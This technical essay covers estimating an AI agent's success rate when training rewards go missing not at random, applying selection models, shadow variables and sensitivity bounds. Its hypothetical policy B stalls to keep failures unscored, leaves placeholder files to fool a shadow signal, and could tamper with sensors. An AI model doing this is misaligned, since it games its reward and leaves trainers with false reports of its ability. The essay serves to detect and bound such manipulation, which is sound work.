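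The forecast should come from something the agent doesn't control. An agent's stated confidence, like a pollution alert from a local government whose air is being monitored, comes from the party being judged. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, found that local governments were about 10% more likely to issue alerts on days when certain monitors were scheduled to run. Governments use these alerts to ask people to drive less and save energy, so issuing them on those days could lower the recorded pollution.

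### Checking with an independent instrument

Zou mainly asks whether pollution itself changes when monitors are running. Many sites measured particles only every sixth day, on dates the EPA published in advance. A satellite passed over every day, so Zou could compare monitored and unmonitored days at 1,193 sites between 2001 and 2013.

Particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when the county's readings in the previous month had been above the annual limit. There was no gap at sites with daily monitoring, and it disappeared after a site closed, even though the six-day calendar continued. It disappeared because pollution rose on the former monitoring days and changed little on the others. This suggests that people had been cutting pollution on monitored days, not moving it to other days.

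The missing readings in this study followed a fixed calendar, so pollution levels did not affect which days went unrecorded. The recorded average was still too low because monitoring affected pollution. A missingness graph would show this effect as an arrow from O to R, which Mohan and Pearl's graphs normally exclude.

The same thing can happen in training when an agent can tell whether an attempt will be scored. Suppose a coin flip selects half the attempts for scoring, and the agent succeeds on 60% of the attempts it knows will be scored and 50% of the others. The trainer would record 60% when the true rate is 55%. Random selection can still bias the recorded rate if the agent finds out the choice in time to act on it. Follow-up scoring avoids this because the trainer draws the sample after the attempts are over.

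The trainer could also run a second check on every attempt, whether or not the main grader returns a score. It might test whether a saved copy of the agent's project still builds on a machine the agent can't reach. If, as before, the project builds after 90% of successes and 30% of failures, then for B it would build after 78% of scored attempts and 33% of unscored ones. For C, it would build after 78% of attempts in both groups.

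The second check can be crude. Zou's satellite measured the whole column of air above a 10-kilometre square once a day, at about 10:30 a.m., while the ground monitors averaged the air at one point over 24 hours. The comparison works because there was no reason to expect the satellite's errors to follow a six-day cycle. A trainer similarly needs grounds to believe that the build check makes the same errors on scored and unscored attempts. If scored attempts build more often only because the agent had time to tidy its files, the gap in build rates will overstate the difference in success.

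Zou's tests at daily sites and closed sites suggest a way to look for such errors. The trainer could repeat the comparison on attempts that lost their scores to a known random fault, where there should be no gap. If a gap appears, the check treats the two groups differently. The trainer should also keep the build results out of the reward, or the check will stop being independent evidence.

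## Selection models and shadow variables

A second check, such as the build test, can show that B's unscored attempts differ from its scored ones. To turn that difference into a success rate, the trainer needs a model of how rewards and recording are related. Since the 1970s, economists have used two linked equations, one for the outcome and one for whether it is observed. A newer approach uses a later signal that depends on the reward but not on whether the reward was recorded. Both approaches can recover B's true success rate of 50%, but only under conditions that an agent may be able to break.

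### Two equations and a correction term

The best-known selection model comes from Heckman's *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (1977, final version 1979). Heckman studied women's wages, which researchers observe only for women who have jobs. A woman takes a job if it pays more than her time at home is worth to her, so the observed wages aren't a random sample of what all women could earn.

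The same model works for a reward that can take any value, such as the speed of a program the agent writes:

R = xβ + u

O = 1 if zγ + v > 0, and O = 0 otherwise

Here x and z are recorded characteristics of the attempt, such as the length of the task, and β and γ are their weights. The terms u and v stand for everything the records leave out. The model assumes that both follow normal distributions, u with standard deviation σ and v with standard deviation 1, and that their correlation is ρ. This correlation is the link between the equations. If ρ is positive, unrecorded influences that raise the reward also make a score more likely, so the recorded rewards are too high on average:

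E[R | x, z, O = 1] = xβ + ρσ λ(zγ)

The correction term λ(c), known as the inverse Mills ratio, is the height of the standard normal curve at c divided by the area to its left. It is large for attempts that had little chance of a score. If σ is 10 points and ρ is 0.5, the recorded rewards average 3.2 points too high among attempts with a 60% chance of a score, but only 0.5 points too high among attempts with a 95% chance.

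Heckman saw that this turns the problem of missing outcomes into one of a missing explanatory variable, which an analyst can estimate and add. The trainer first uses all the attempts to predict O from z, and calculates λ for each scored attempt. The trainer then fits an ordinary regression of R on x and λ to the scored attempts. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ, and a value near zero suggests that selection has caused little bias.

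### Where the correction gets its information

The second step has to separate the effect of λ from the effect of x. This is easiest if z includes a variable that affects whether the reward is recorded but not the reward itself, because the trainer can then compare attempts with the same expected reward but different chances of being recorded. Economists call this condition an exclusion restriction. If x and z contain the same variables, only the curvature of λ separates the two effects, and that curvature comes from the assumption of normal errors.

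*Sample Selection Models in R* (Toomet and Henningsen, 2008) shows the difference with three simulations of 500 cases each. The true correlation was −0.7 and the true intercept of the outcome equation was 0. The table gives the estimates, with standard errors in brackets.

| What predicts selection | Estimated correlation | Estimated intercept |
|---|---|---|
| A variable that doesn't affect the outcome | −0.54 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.13) |
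| A variable that also affects the outcome | −0.13 (0.73) | −0.55 (0.56) |
| The same, with ten times the range | −0.77 (0.09) | 0.19 (0.14) |

In the second row, the model provides very little evidence about whether selection matters. It performs better in the third row because almost every case is observed at one end of the wider range, so selection has little effect there.

Cases like these matter even more without the assumption of normal errors. Arellano (2008), in *Tobit and Selection Models*, explains that a continuous variable that affects only selection can then identify how the outcome changes with x, but not the outcome's overall level. A trainer who wants B's success rate needs that level, and finding it requires some cases that are almost certain to be observed.

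If the errors aren't normal, the model can give a wrong estimate with a small standard error. Toomet and Henningsen also simulated skewed errors, in a version of the model with two possible outcomes for each case. The estimate of one intercept was −0.55, with a standard error of 0.06, when the true value was 0. When they added a variable that affected only selection, the estimate was further off, at −0.71, and the fitting program warned that it might not have found the best solution.

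### Describing scored and unscored attempts separately

A selection model starts with all attempts and then asks which ones get a score. A pattern-mixture model starts with the scored and unscored groups and describes the rewards in each:

Selection model: P(R, O) = P(R) × P(O | R)

Pattern-mixture model: P(R, O) = P(O) × P(R | O)

In the selection model for B, 50% of attempts succeed, and successes get a score with probability 0.96 and failures with probability 0.24. In the pattern-mixture model, 60% of attempts get a score, and 80% of the scored attempts and 5% of the unscored ones succeed. Bayes' rule converts one description into the other. For example, the probability that a success gets a score is 0.6 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.96.

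The two descriptions are equivalent, but they differ in which numbers the trainer can read from the log. In the pattern-mixture model, the trainer can read the 60% and the 80%, so only the 5% needs an outside assumption. In the selection model, the trainer can't read any of its three numbers. Molenberghs, Michiels and colleagues (1998), in *Monotone missing data and pattern-mixture models*, report the statistician Roderick Little's view that pattern-mixture models are more honest for this reason. According to *Nonignorable missing data*, Little also warned that complicated models can leave analysts "lulled into a false sense of complacency" about what the data can't identify.

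Molenberghs, Michiels and colleagues think that the choice between selection models and pattern-mixture models should depend on the question, and that a general debate about which is better is unhelpful. A selection model suits a trainer who wants to know how a change in the agent's behaviour would affect the records, because it includes the probability that a failure gets a score. A pattern-mixture model is the clearer way to state a guess about the missing scores.

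### A signal that depends on the reward

Heckman's model works best with a variable that affects recording but not the reward. A shadow variable, by contrast, is related to the reward and is connected with recording only through the reward. Wang and colleagues give the example of a study of children's mental health in which some teachers' assessments were missing. Parents' reports could serve as the shadow variable, since they should agree with the teachers' assessments without affecting whether a teacher submits one.

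Suppose that another job starts from the files that each of B's attempts leaves behind, and the log shows whether that job runs without errors. Among scored attempts, it runs after 90% of successes and 20% of failures. Among unscored attempts, it runs after 23.5%, or 94 of the 400. If the 90% and 20% also hold for unscored attempts, and q is the share of these that succeeded, then

0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.235

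This gives q = 0.035/0.7 = 0.05. The 400 blanks therefore contain 20 successes, and B's overall success rate is 50%, which is correct. The trainer can calculate this without recovering any missing scores or assuming that errors are normally distributed.

### The conditions and the bridge function

Wei and colleagues apply this idea to sequential decisions. Their shadow variable is the next state, S′, which the log usually contains even when the reward is missing. For example, after a patient skips a questionnaire, the hospital still records the next laboratory results. Their method needs four conditions.

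- Exclusion: given the state, action and reward, the next state is independent of whether the reward was recorded. In the example, the next job must be as likely to run after an unscored failure as after a scored one, and likewise for successes.
- Relevance: among scored attempts, the next state is related to the reward even after accounting for the state and action. Here the job runs after 90% of successes and 20% of failures.
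- Positivity: successes and failures must each have some chance of a score and some chance of going unscored, as B's do.
- Completeness: the next state varies enough with the reward to distinguish every possible reward, and has no variation that the reward can't distinguish.

Completeness requires that any function of the reward that averages zero given every possible next state must itself be zero, and that the same holds with the reward and the next state exchanged. When both take finitely many values, the trainer can check this with a matrix of the probability of each next state given each reward. Here the columns are (0.9, 0.1) for success and (0.2, 0.8) for failure. Because the two columns differ, the matrix has an inverse, so both conditions hold.

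The first part ensures, along with some technical conditions, that a bridge function like the one in the build example exists, and the second ensures that there is only one. In symbols, the bridge function b satisfies

E[b(S, A, S′) | R, S, A] = R

Here b is 8/7 when the next job runs and −2/7 when it doesn't, which again gives 20 successes among the 400 blanks.

Completeness fails if the reward has more levels than the signal. Suppose some unscored attempts deserve half credit, and the job runs after 40% of those attempts. The 23.5% could then arise if 5% of the unscored attempts are full successes, or if none are and 17.5% deserve half credit. The average reward of the unscored attempts lies between 0.05 and 0.0875, which is still a much narrower range than the 0 to 1 the trainer would face without the signal.

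Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, calculate bounds of this kind for missing customer ratings. They have a language model read each customer's conversation with the service staff and use its assessment as a "weak" shadow variable, meaning one that needn't satisfy completeness. In experiments with real conversations, their intervals were about 89% narrower than intervals that used no such signal. They also found that once they knew a customer's actual rating, the assessments gave little or no further help in predicting whether the customer would submit it, as exclusion requires. A trainer couldn't assume the same result, because the agent writes much of the transcript the language model would read.

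### Three steps and two tests

Wei and colleagues want to estimate how well a new policy would do, using records from an old one. Their procedure has three steps.

1. Learn the bridge function for each time step from the records that contain a reward. Because averages over every possible reward are hard to estimate directly, one function proposes bridge values while a second looks for cases where those values are systematically wrong.
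2. Replace each missing reward with its bridge value. Then work backwards from the last step, estimating the value of each state and action as the reward plus the value of what follows.
3. Average the resulting values over the states in which attempts begin.

Only the new policy can depend on whether the last reward was missing, as a doctor might choose a gentler treatment after a missing test result. This restriction on the old policy matters when the old policy belongs to a strategic agent.

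In the simulations, higher rewards were more likely to be recorded, and between 20% and 80% of rewards were missing. Over 50 runs per setting, the bridge method had the lowest average squared error at every sample size from 64 to 2,048 records, and its error kept falling as the data grew. The error levelled off for two other methods, one that dropped the missing rewards and one that weighted the recorded ones. With 512 records of eight steps each, the bridge method's squared error was about 0.01, while the next best method's was above 0.1. The gap was smaller when the reward was a simpler function of the states, and two of the other methods were then competitive with 80% missing.

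The second test used hospital records of 13,943 sepsis patients, with ten four-hour steps per patient. The reward was the improvement in a patient's organ-failure score. All the rewards were available, so the researchers deleted some by a rule that made low rewards more likely to disappear. The table shows the estimated value of the new policy.

| Rewards deleted | All rewards kept | Bridge method | Weighting | Dropping missing rewards | Predicting from recorded rewards |
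|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.94 | 2.99 | 4.15 | 4.54 | 6.22 |
| 40% | 2.81 | 3.39 | 5.58 | 5.81 | 9.55 |
| 60% | 2.46 | 3.81 | 7.10 | 7.33 | 13.17 |
| 80% | 2.32 | 4.98 | 11.91 | 11.76 | 20.02 |

The estimates in the first column fall because the new policy lowers the dose after a missing reward, so it lowers the dose more often when more rewards are deleted.

The bridge method was clearly the best of the four. Wei and colleagues say that it stays close to the full-data estimate even when many rewards are missing, but with 80% missing it gives more than twice the full-data estimate. The test also favoured the method. The deletion rule used only the current state, action and reward, so exclusion held by design. The recorded state included the organ-failure score, so an analyst could nearly recover the reward by subtracting one score from the next. The remaining error therefore probably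 comes from the difficulty of fitting the models, and would occur even if patients and doctors behaved exactly as the method assumes.

### When the agent improves the signal

Now suppose B learns to leave placeholder files behind when its score is going to be missing, so that the next job runs after half of its hidden failures. Its 20 hidden successes still produce 18 runs, and its 380 hidden failures now produce 190. The job runs after 208 of the 400 unscored attempts, or 52%. The trainer still sees 90% and 20% among scored attempts, and calculates

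q = (0.52 − 0.2) / 0.7 ≈ 0.46

This puts B's overall success rate at 66%, above A's 60%, though B still solves only half of its tasks. A smaller change would also have put B ahead, since B overtakes A once the job runs after about 38% of its hidden failures.

Exclusion has failed, because the job runs after 20% of scored failures and 50% of unscored ones. The other three conditions still hold, and the trainer would find nothing wrong with relevance or completeness in the scored attempts. Exclusion is the condition the log can't confirm, because a direct test would have to compare scored and unscored attempts with the same true reward. *Causal Inference With Outcome-Dependent Missingness And Self-Censoring* (2023) describes such a test as impossible in general, but offers one for a special case in which the treatment under study is the shadow variable.

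Training can produce this behaviour even if the agent doesn't plan it. If the trainer uses bridge values as rewards, updates reinforce improving the signal, as in the build example, but only on unscored attempts. This difference between scored and unscored attempts violates exclusion.

An agent can also break exclusion by using the signal to decide what to submit. Suppose B tests whether the next job would run, and is much more likely to let a failure go to the grader if it would. The job might then run after 60 of the 120 scored failures but only 40 of the 380 unscored ones. The trainer would assume that the job runs after 50% of all failures, see that it runs after 14.5% of the blanks, and calculate a success rate of −89% among the blanks. Since a success rate can't be negative, the trainer could at least tell that a condition had failed.

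Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, finds the same conflict in lending. A lender sees whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, and it chooses applicants by predicting repayment. The lender has reason to use any characteristic that predicts repayment well, and once it does, that characteristic can't satisfy exclusion. Bücker reanalysed a published credit-scoring study and a second, much larger dataset, and found no usable shadow variable in either.

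The agent can also damage the other conditions. If B makes the next job run after 85% of all its failures, scored or not, exclusion holds but relevance almost disappears. Chance variation in the signal would originally have given q a standard error of about 3 points, but dividing by a gap of 0.05 instead of 0.7 raises it to about 35 points. Bücker shows that such a weak signal still identifies the answer in principle, but that a valid confidence interval widens without limit as relevance approaches zero.

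Positivity begins to fail if B hides nearly all its failures. If only five failures are scored, the trainer has to estimate the 20% from those five. About a third of the time, the job would not run after any of them, and the trainer would infer that 25% of the blanks are successes when only 4% are.

### Signals outside the agent's reach

A good signal must depend on whether the agent did the task, and the agent must have no other way to influence it. *Nonparametric Estimation of Path-specific Effects in Presence of Nonignorable Missing Covariates* (2024) uses a medical example in which some people don't report how much they drink. The shadow variable is alcoholic hepatitis, a liver disease that doctors diagnose from laboratory data. Long-term drinking can cause the disease, but leaving a question blank on a form doesn't change the laboratory result.

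For a coding agent, the closest equivalent might be a set of private tests that a separate machine runs on a saved copy of the work. The agent shouldn't see the results before its score is final, or it could use them to decide what to submit. The tests should run the same way whether or not the main grader returned a score. A human reviewer could provide the signal instead, as long as nobody tells the reviewer which attempts have scores. As with the build check, the trainer must keep the signal out of the reward.

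The next state in a reinforcement learning log is a poor candidate by this standard, because the agent's actions produce it. Wei and colleagues justify exclusion by arguing that whether a doctor records an outcome depends on the patient's current condition, not on later events. That is reasonable for a patient's next laboratory results, but an agent that expects its score to go missing can act to change the next state. Wei and colleagues also suggest using several future states, which may contain more information about the reward. But an agent that notices a missing score can change what it does next, and those later states will then depend on O as well as R.

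Exclusion can fail even if the agent has no influence over the signal. As with the build check, attempts that run out of time may leave untidy files that fail the private tests more often, which would make the method infer too few successes among the blanks. This error would be small for B, because only 20 of its blanks are successes, but it could be large for a policy that was often close to succeeding when time ran out.

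### What a fitted model can detect

A selection model can fit B's log perfectly and still provide no information about the blanks. Suppose an analyst adapts Heckman's model to a reward of 0 or 1 by assuming that a success occurs when an unobserved quality exceeds a threshold. If the log contains no other variables, the model can fit the counts of 480, 120 and 400 with any correlation between that quality and whether the reward is recorded.

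| Assumed correlation ρ | B's success rate |
|---|---|
| −1 | 88% |
| 0 | 80% |
| 0.94 | 50% |
| 1 | 48% |

The analyst chooses ρ, and the model returns the corresponding success rate. *Identification, Doubly Robust Estimation, and Semiparametric Efficiency Theory of Nonignorable Missing Data* (2015) points out that specifying a formula for the missingness mechanism doesn't necessarily help. Adding task characteristics would let the software estimate ρ, but without a variable that affects only recording, the estimate would depend on the normal curve. An agent like B may not follow that curve. In the forecast example, it always finishes when it expects to succeed and stalls 80% of the time when it expects to fail, which is closer to an abrupt change than a smooth one.

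The model becomes informative if the trainer controls something that affects whether scores are recorded. Suppose B's failures go unscored because its programs run past the grader's time limit. The trainer picks another 1,000 attempts at random and sets a much longer limit for them, without telling the agent. This time the grader records 500 successes and 420 failures, and leaves 80 blanks. The recorded success rate falls from 80% to 54%.

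How long the grader waits can't affect whether a finished program is correct, so the fall must come from which attempts get scores. Heckman describes the same symptom in wage data, where having children can appear to lower a woman's wage when it affects only whether she works. If the fall remains among attempts with similar records, the trainer has evidence that rewards are missing not at random. The trainer can also compare A and B without assuming a normal curve, because B's success rate must lie between 50% and 58%, depending on the 80 blanks, and that whole range is below A's 60%.

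If B learns of the longer wait and stalls past it too, the grader will still leave 400 blanks. The trainer then learns nothing new about them, but the original range of 48% to 88% remains valid. A manipulated shadow variable is more dangerous because it produces a precise but wrong estimate.

The data can sometimes reveal that a shadow variable is invalid. In the example, the next job must run after between 20% and 90% of the unscored attempts, because any other figure would imply a success rate below 0% or above 100%. This check catches only extreme manipulation, since B could pass it while making the job run after as many as 90% of its hidden failures. Comparing the results with a second signal is a better check, because two valid signals should give the same success rate apart from chance. If private tests imply a 5% success rate for the unscored attempts and the next job implies 46%,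 at least one of the signals is invalid. Agreement is weaker evidence that both are valid, because the agent may have inflated both.

The trainer can test exclusion directly with follow-up scoring. In a random sample of 40 blanks, about 38 would be failures, and the trainer could check whether the next job ran after about 8 of them, as exclusion predicts, or after about 19. The sample would also give a direct estimate of the blanks' success rate, so the signal would hardly be needed for that batch. It would be more useful between follow-ups, when the trainer could draw another sample if the job suddenly began running more or less often after unscored attempts.

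## Sensitivity analysis

If a trainer has no signal that the agent can't affect and no way to score the unscored attempts afterwards, the trainer has to make an assumption about their rewards. A sensitivity analysis shows how a conclusion changes as that assumption changes. For policies A and B, it varies the assumed success rate of B's unscored attempts and reports which policy succeeds more often at each rate.

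### Worst-case bounds

The simplest analysis assumes nothing about the blanks. If every reward lies between a lowest value g₀ and a highest value g₁, then, as Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, shows, the records place the average reward between

E[R | O = 1] × P(O = 1) + g₀ × P(O = 0)

and

E[R | O = 1] × P(O = 1) + g₁ × P(O = 0)

For B these are 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.48 + 0.4 = 0.88. When rewards are 0 or 1, the width of the range equals the share of attempts that went unscored. Sampling error widens the range further, to roughly 45% to 90% for B with 1,000 attempts.

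A's 60% falls inside B's range, so the records don't show which policy is better. B could be anywhere from 12 points worse than A to 28 points better.

Wide bounds can still rule out a policy. *Post-Selection Inference for Partially Identified Parameters* (2024) counts an option as possibly the best if its upper bound is at least as high as every option's lower bound. A policy with 50 successes, 450 failures and 500 blanks has a success rate between 5% and 55%. A's lower bound is above 55%, so the trainer can discard this policy in favour of A even though half its scores are missing. A and B both pass the test.

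If the trainer still has to pick one, the choice depends on the decision rule. A trainer who wants the best worst case picks A, which guarantees 60% against B's 48%. Minimizing the largest possible regret leads to B instead, because choosing B loses at most 12 points, while choosing A could lose 28. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, recommends combining bounds with explicit decision criteria instead of settling on one of several theories that fit the data equally well. Here the second rule leads to the worse policy because it gives weight to an 88% success rate for B, whose true rate is far lower.

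Many analysts find such bounds too cautious to be useful. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran used them for surveys in 1953 and abandoned them for that reason. Manski responds with a "Law of Decreasing Credibility", which holds that stronger assumptions make an inference less credible. A trainer can add weak assumptions first and see how much they narrow the range. Assuming that B's unscored attempts succeed no more often than its scored ones lowers the top of the range from 88% to 80%, but A still falls inside it.

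### Exponential tilting

Between assuming nothing and assuming that rewards are missing at random, an analyst can vary a single number. In exponential tilting, the rewards of unscored attempts follow the same distribution as those of scored attempts with the same records X, except that each reward r gets extra weight e^(αr):

P(R = r | X, O = 0) = P(R = r | X, O = 1) × e^(αr) / E[e^(αR) | X, O = 1]

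The denominator makes the probabilities add to 1. The sensitivity parameter is α. At α = 0 the rewards are missing at random, and a negative α means unscored attempts did worse. Scharfstein, Nabi and colleagues (2021), in *Semiparametric Sensitivity Analysis*, use the same formula for treatment effects and trace it to work by Robins, Rotnitzky and Scharfstein in 2000. They point out that it places no restriction on the observed data, so every value of α fits the log equally well.

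When the reward is success or failure, the formula reduces to

odds of success if unscored = e^α × odds of success if scored

By Bayes' rule, e^α is also the odds that a success goes unscored divided by the odds that a failure goes unscored. For B, the first reading gives (20/380) / (480/120) and the second gives (20/480) / (380/120). Both equal 1/76, so α is about −4.3.

The trainer doesn't know this number and would report a table like the following.

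| How many times lower the odds of success are among blanks | Blanks that succeed | B's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (missing at random) | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 44% | 66% |
| 9.3 | 30% | 60% |
| 20 | 17% | 55% |
| 76 (the truth) | 5% | 50% |

The fourth row is the tipping point, where B ties with A at 600 successes. To get there, B needs 120 of its 400 blanks to be successes. That is 30%, or odds of 0.43, compared with odds of 4 among scored attempts. Anyone who believes the odds of success are more than about nine times lower among blanks than among scored attempts should prefer A.

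Judging whether a factor of nine is plausible takes outside evidence. Scharfstein and colleagues describe one of the earliest sensitivity analyses, in which Cornfield and colleagues (1959) asked whether a hidden trait, such as a gene, could explain why smokers got lung cancer nine times as often as non-smokers. The trait would have had to be at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody had found one like that. Their argument worked because they had grounds for thinking nine was implausible. For B, however, the true factor is eight times larger than the tipping point.

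The table also uses one factor for all attempts. In the example where B's stated confidence matches its real forecast 80% of the time, the true factor is about 186 among attempts where B says it will succeed and 23 among the others. If the trainer had B's real forecasts, the factor would be 1 in both groups. A plausible range for α therefore depends on what the pipeline logs. *Estimation with missing not at random binary outcomes via exponential tilts* (2025) estimates the tilt from data by assuming a formula for it, but that formula is itself an untestable assumption, as in selection models.

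### How analysts choose a range

In the asthma trial with irregular appointments, Smith and colleagues had to decide how strongly a patient's symptoms might affect whether an assessment took place. Patients rated their symptoms from 0 to 6, with higher scores meaning worse asthma. The researchers first tried tilts from −0.6 to 0.6 in each group. They then asked a clinician, who said an average score of 3.0 or higher, or 1.2 or lower, would be implausible. They dropped tilts above 0.49 in the home-visit group and above 0.20 in the control group because these pushed the average past 3.0.

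With no tilt, the home visits lowered symptoms by 0.39 points at six months, but the 95% interval (−0.84 to 0.06) included zero. If assessments depended on symptoms in the same way in both groups, the evidence for an effect stayed weak. With a tilt of −0.2 in the home-visit group only, the estimate became −0.63 (interval −1.09 to −0.17). The conclusion depended mainly on whether the two groups missed assessments for different reasons. A comparison between A and B has the same weakness, since only B loses scores.

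A trainer can't simply copy the asthma range, because the tilt is per point. A tilt of 0.6 means a factor of 1.8 for each point and about 37 across the six-point scale. For a reward of 0 or 1, which spans only one point, tilts between −0.6 and 0.6 would put B between 75% and 83% and make its lead over A look secure. With a factor of 37, B could be as low as 52%.

Analysts can also start from a plausible outcome rate and work back to the tilt. In *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023) asked how well a model of ten-year deaths among heart patients would predict deaths in a second group, without using that group's outcomes. The death rate in the first group was 18.6%, so they allowed anything from half to double that rate, which gave tilts from −0.95 to 1.25. An outcome rate is easier than a tilt to discuss with someone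 who knows the subject. But if a trainer allowed the success rate among B's blanks to be as low as 40%, half the scored rate, B's overall rate would still be 64%, ahead of A's.

*Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (Rubinstein, Agniel and colleagues, 2024) varies the share of blanks that are informative and treats the rest like scored attempts with the same records. If a share s of B's blanks is informative and all of those attempts failed, B's success rate is 0.80 − 0.32s, which falls to A's 0.60 at s = 0.625. B is sure to be ahead only if fewer than 250 of its 400 blanks are informative. This method suits a trainer whose servers keep their own record of faults. If recorded faults account for only a few dozen of the blanks, the trainer has no basis for ranking B first.

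### Comparing tasks that both policies get scored

Another approach is to compare the policies only on tasks where both would get a score. Lee developed it in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (2008, final version 2009) to find out whether Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people, raised wages. The programme also affected who had a job, and people without jobs have no wage to record. Four years after the study began, more than 40% of participants were out of work, and the worst-case bounds on the effect ran from −0.75 to 0.80 on a logarithmic scale. With this approach, the bounds on the effect at week 90 were 4.2% to 4.3%, although 54% of wages were missing.

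The method requires random assignment and monotonicity, the assumption that the treatment changes whether an outcome is observed in only one direction. Here, monotonicity means that any task that gets a score under B would also get one under A, which is true because A always gets a score. If each policy attempts its own random sample of tasks, the calculation is as follows.

1. A gets scores for 100% of its attempts and B for 60%, so the share of A's scored attempts to trim is (1 − 0.6)/1 = 40%.
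2. B's success rate on the shared kind of task is its recorded rate, 480/600 = 80%.
3. A's records don't show which 600 of its attempts were on such tasks. If the 400 others were all successes, A succeeded on 200 of the 600, or 33%. If the 400 others were all failures, A succeeded on all 600.
4. B minus A therefore lies between 80 − 100 = −20 points and 80 − 33 = +47 points.

This range is wider than the −12 to +28 points for all tasks, because A's overall success rate is known exactly while its rate on the shared tasks is not. If both policies had attempted the same 1,000 tasks, the trainer could look up A's results on the 600 tasks where B got a score. Even then, the comparison would leave out the tasks on which B mostly fails, so B could win without being the better policy overall.

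Monotonicity becomes doubtful when both policies lose scores. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (Okamoto, 2023) gives a numerical example in which 2.5% of people violate it and the bounds run from 0.02 to 1.46, although the true effect is 0. Allowing treatment to make up to 5% of the people observed without it go missing widens the bounds to −0.04 to 1.53, which include the true effect. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (Semenova, 2020) found that monotonicity failed in the Job Corps data. Letting the direction of treatment's effect on missingness vary with people's recorded characteristics still gave a wage effect of 4.0% to 4.6% at week 90, so the failure mattered little there.

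It could do much more damage in training. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time and a random fault loses 40% of its scores, leaving 300 successes and 300 failures. An update then changes only which scores go missing, so that they follow B's pattern and leave 480 successes and 120 failures. The scored share is 60% both times, so Lee's method trims nothing and reports an improvement of exactly 30 points, although the agent hasn't improved on any task. As a partial check for such cases, Lee suggests comparing the recorded characteristics of the two scored groups. This would catch the change if the newly hidden failures were mostly on long or difficult tasks, but not if they resembled the rest of the log.

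### When training changes the missingness

A range based on past human dropout cannot justify limits on the tilt for an agent in training. A clinician can rule out some average symptom scores from experience of similar patients, whom nobody had selected for missing appointments at convenient times. Masking can favour agents whose rewards go missing at convenient times, so an extreme tilt that would be strange in a medical trial can be an ordinary result of training.

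The tilt can also drift after the trainer has chosen a range. The table shows this for the updates from the earlier example, which halved the chance that B's failures got a score and changed nothing else.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scored successes | 480 | 480 |
| Scored failures | 120 | 60 |
| Blanks | 400 | 460 |
| Worst-case range | 48% to 88% | 48% to 94% |
| B's success rate if the odds among blanks are 10 times lower | 59% | 68% |
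| Factor at which B ties with A | 9.3 | 23 |
| True factor | 76 | 176 |
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |

Before the updates, a trainer who considered factors from 1 to 10 would have found the ranking uncertain. After the updates, the same range puts B at least 8 points ahead of A, so hiding more failures has made the wrong conclusion look more robust. The trainer would have to justify the range again at every stage of training, using evidence about the current policy.

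Worst-case bounds are always valid, but they can be too wide to be useful. If nearly every attempt is truncated, as in one of Zhou and colleagues' masking runs, the bounds for a reward of 0 or 1 range from almost 0% to almost 100%. A trainer could set a maximum share of unscored attempts before the run starts and refuse to rank policies that exceed it.

### Training on the lower bound

In the table above, the lower bound stayed at 48% while B hid more failures. For a reward of 0 or 1, this bound is the average of O × R, so a trainer who maximizes it counts every missing score as a failure. The bound is also the limit of exponential tilting as α approaches negative infinity. With any fixed α, hiding failures raises the recorded odds of success, and the formula applies part of that increase to the missing scores. In the table, the estimate with a factor of 10 rose by 9 points, so training on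 it would have rewarded B for hiding failures.

The lower bound also remains valid when a policy is trained to raise it. If training raises the bound to 85%, the policy succeeds at least 85% of the time on those tasks, apart from sampling error, regardless of how its scores go missing. This holds only if the recorded scores are correct, because a false success raises the bound as much as a real one.

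A rising lower bound doesn't prove that the policy has improved. If the range moves from 48%–88% to 60%–70%, the true success rate may have risen by up to 22 points or fallen by up to 28. An improvement is certain only if the new lower bound exceeds the old upper bound.

### What a training report would need to include

Sensitivity analysis shows how fragile a conclusion is, but it can't by itself detect whether an agent is creating blanks strategically. Policy C, whose blanks are random, has the same bounds, table of tilts and tipping point as B. The earlier follow-up sample, with 2 successes among 40 of B's blanks, would give a 95% interval for B's factor of about 20 to 650, entirely beyond the tipping point. That would settle the ranking without showing the agent's reasons for creating the blanks.

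Outsiders can't run even the simplest analysis if a training report gives only B's recorded success rate of 80%. They would need:

- the number of scored successes, scored failures and blanks for each policy, at regular points during training and not only at the end
- for graded rewards, the distribution of recorded scores and the lowest and highest possible reward
- what R means for an attempt that was cut off, including any extra time it assumes
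- the same counts broken down by task length, difficulty and other characteristics fixed before the attempt
- the cause of each blank, and whether the agent could have influenced the software that recorded the cause
- the rule for blanks in training and in the published results, with the dates of any changes to that rule or to the limits
- whether the policies attempted the same tasks, with R and O for each task if they did
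- the results of any follow-up scoring, how the trainer drew the sample and how many of the sampled attempts nobody could score

The first item is enough to calculate the worst-case bounds and the tipping point when the reward is either 0 or 1. Any pipeline that keeps a column for O already has this item.

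## Missing readings, false readings and sensor tampering

Worst-case bounds allow for any pattern of missing scores, but they assume that the recorded scores are correct. An agent can break that assumption through sensor tampering, which means making a sensor give false readings. A cleaning robot that covers its camera makes a reading go missing, so O = 0. If it instead holds a photograph of a tidy room in front of the lens, O = 1, but the recorded reward, written R̂, no longer equals R.

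A trainer can count missing scores and investigate each one, but a false score looks like any other score, so the trainer doesn't know how many scores are false or which attempts have them.

### How much uncertainty false scores add

If a share e of rewards between 0 and 1 is missing, the worst-case range for the average reward has width e. Chen and colleagues prove that no narrower range is possible without further assumptions. If up to a share e of the scores is false instead, the range can be twice as wide. *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (Horowitz and Manski, 1992) shows that the true success rate can then be up to e above or below the recorded one, because some recorded successes may be failures, or the reverse.

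The table applies this to 1,000 attempts in which 80% of the recorded scores are successes.

| Problem with the scores | Range for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 100 are missing | 72% to 82% |
| Up to 100 are false | 70% to 90% |
| Up to 100 are false, all of them failures recorded as successes | 70% to 80% |
| Up to 100 are false, for reasons unrelated to the true reward | 78% to 89% |

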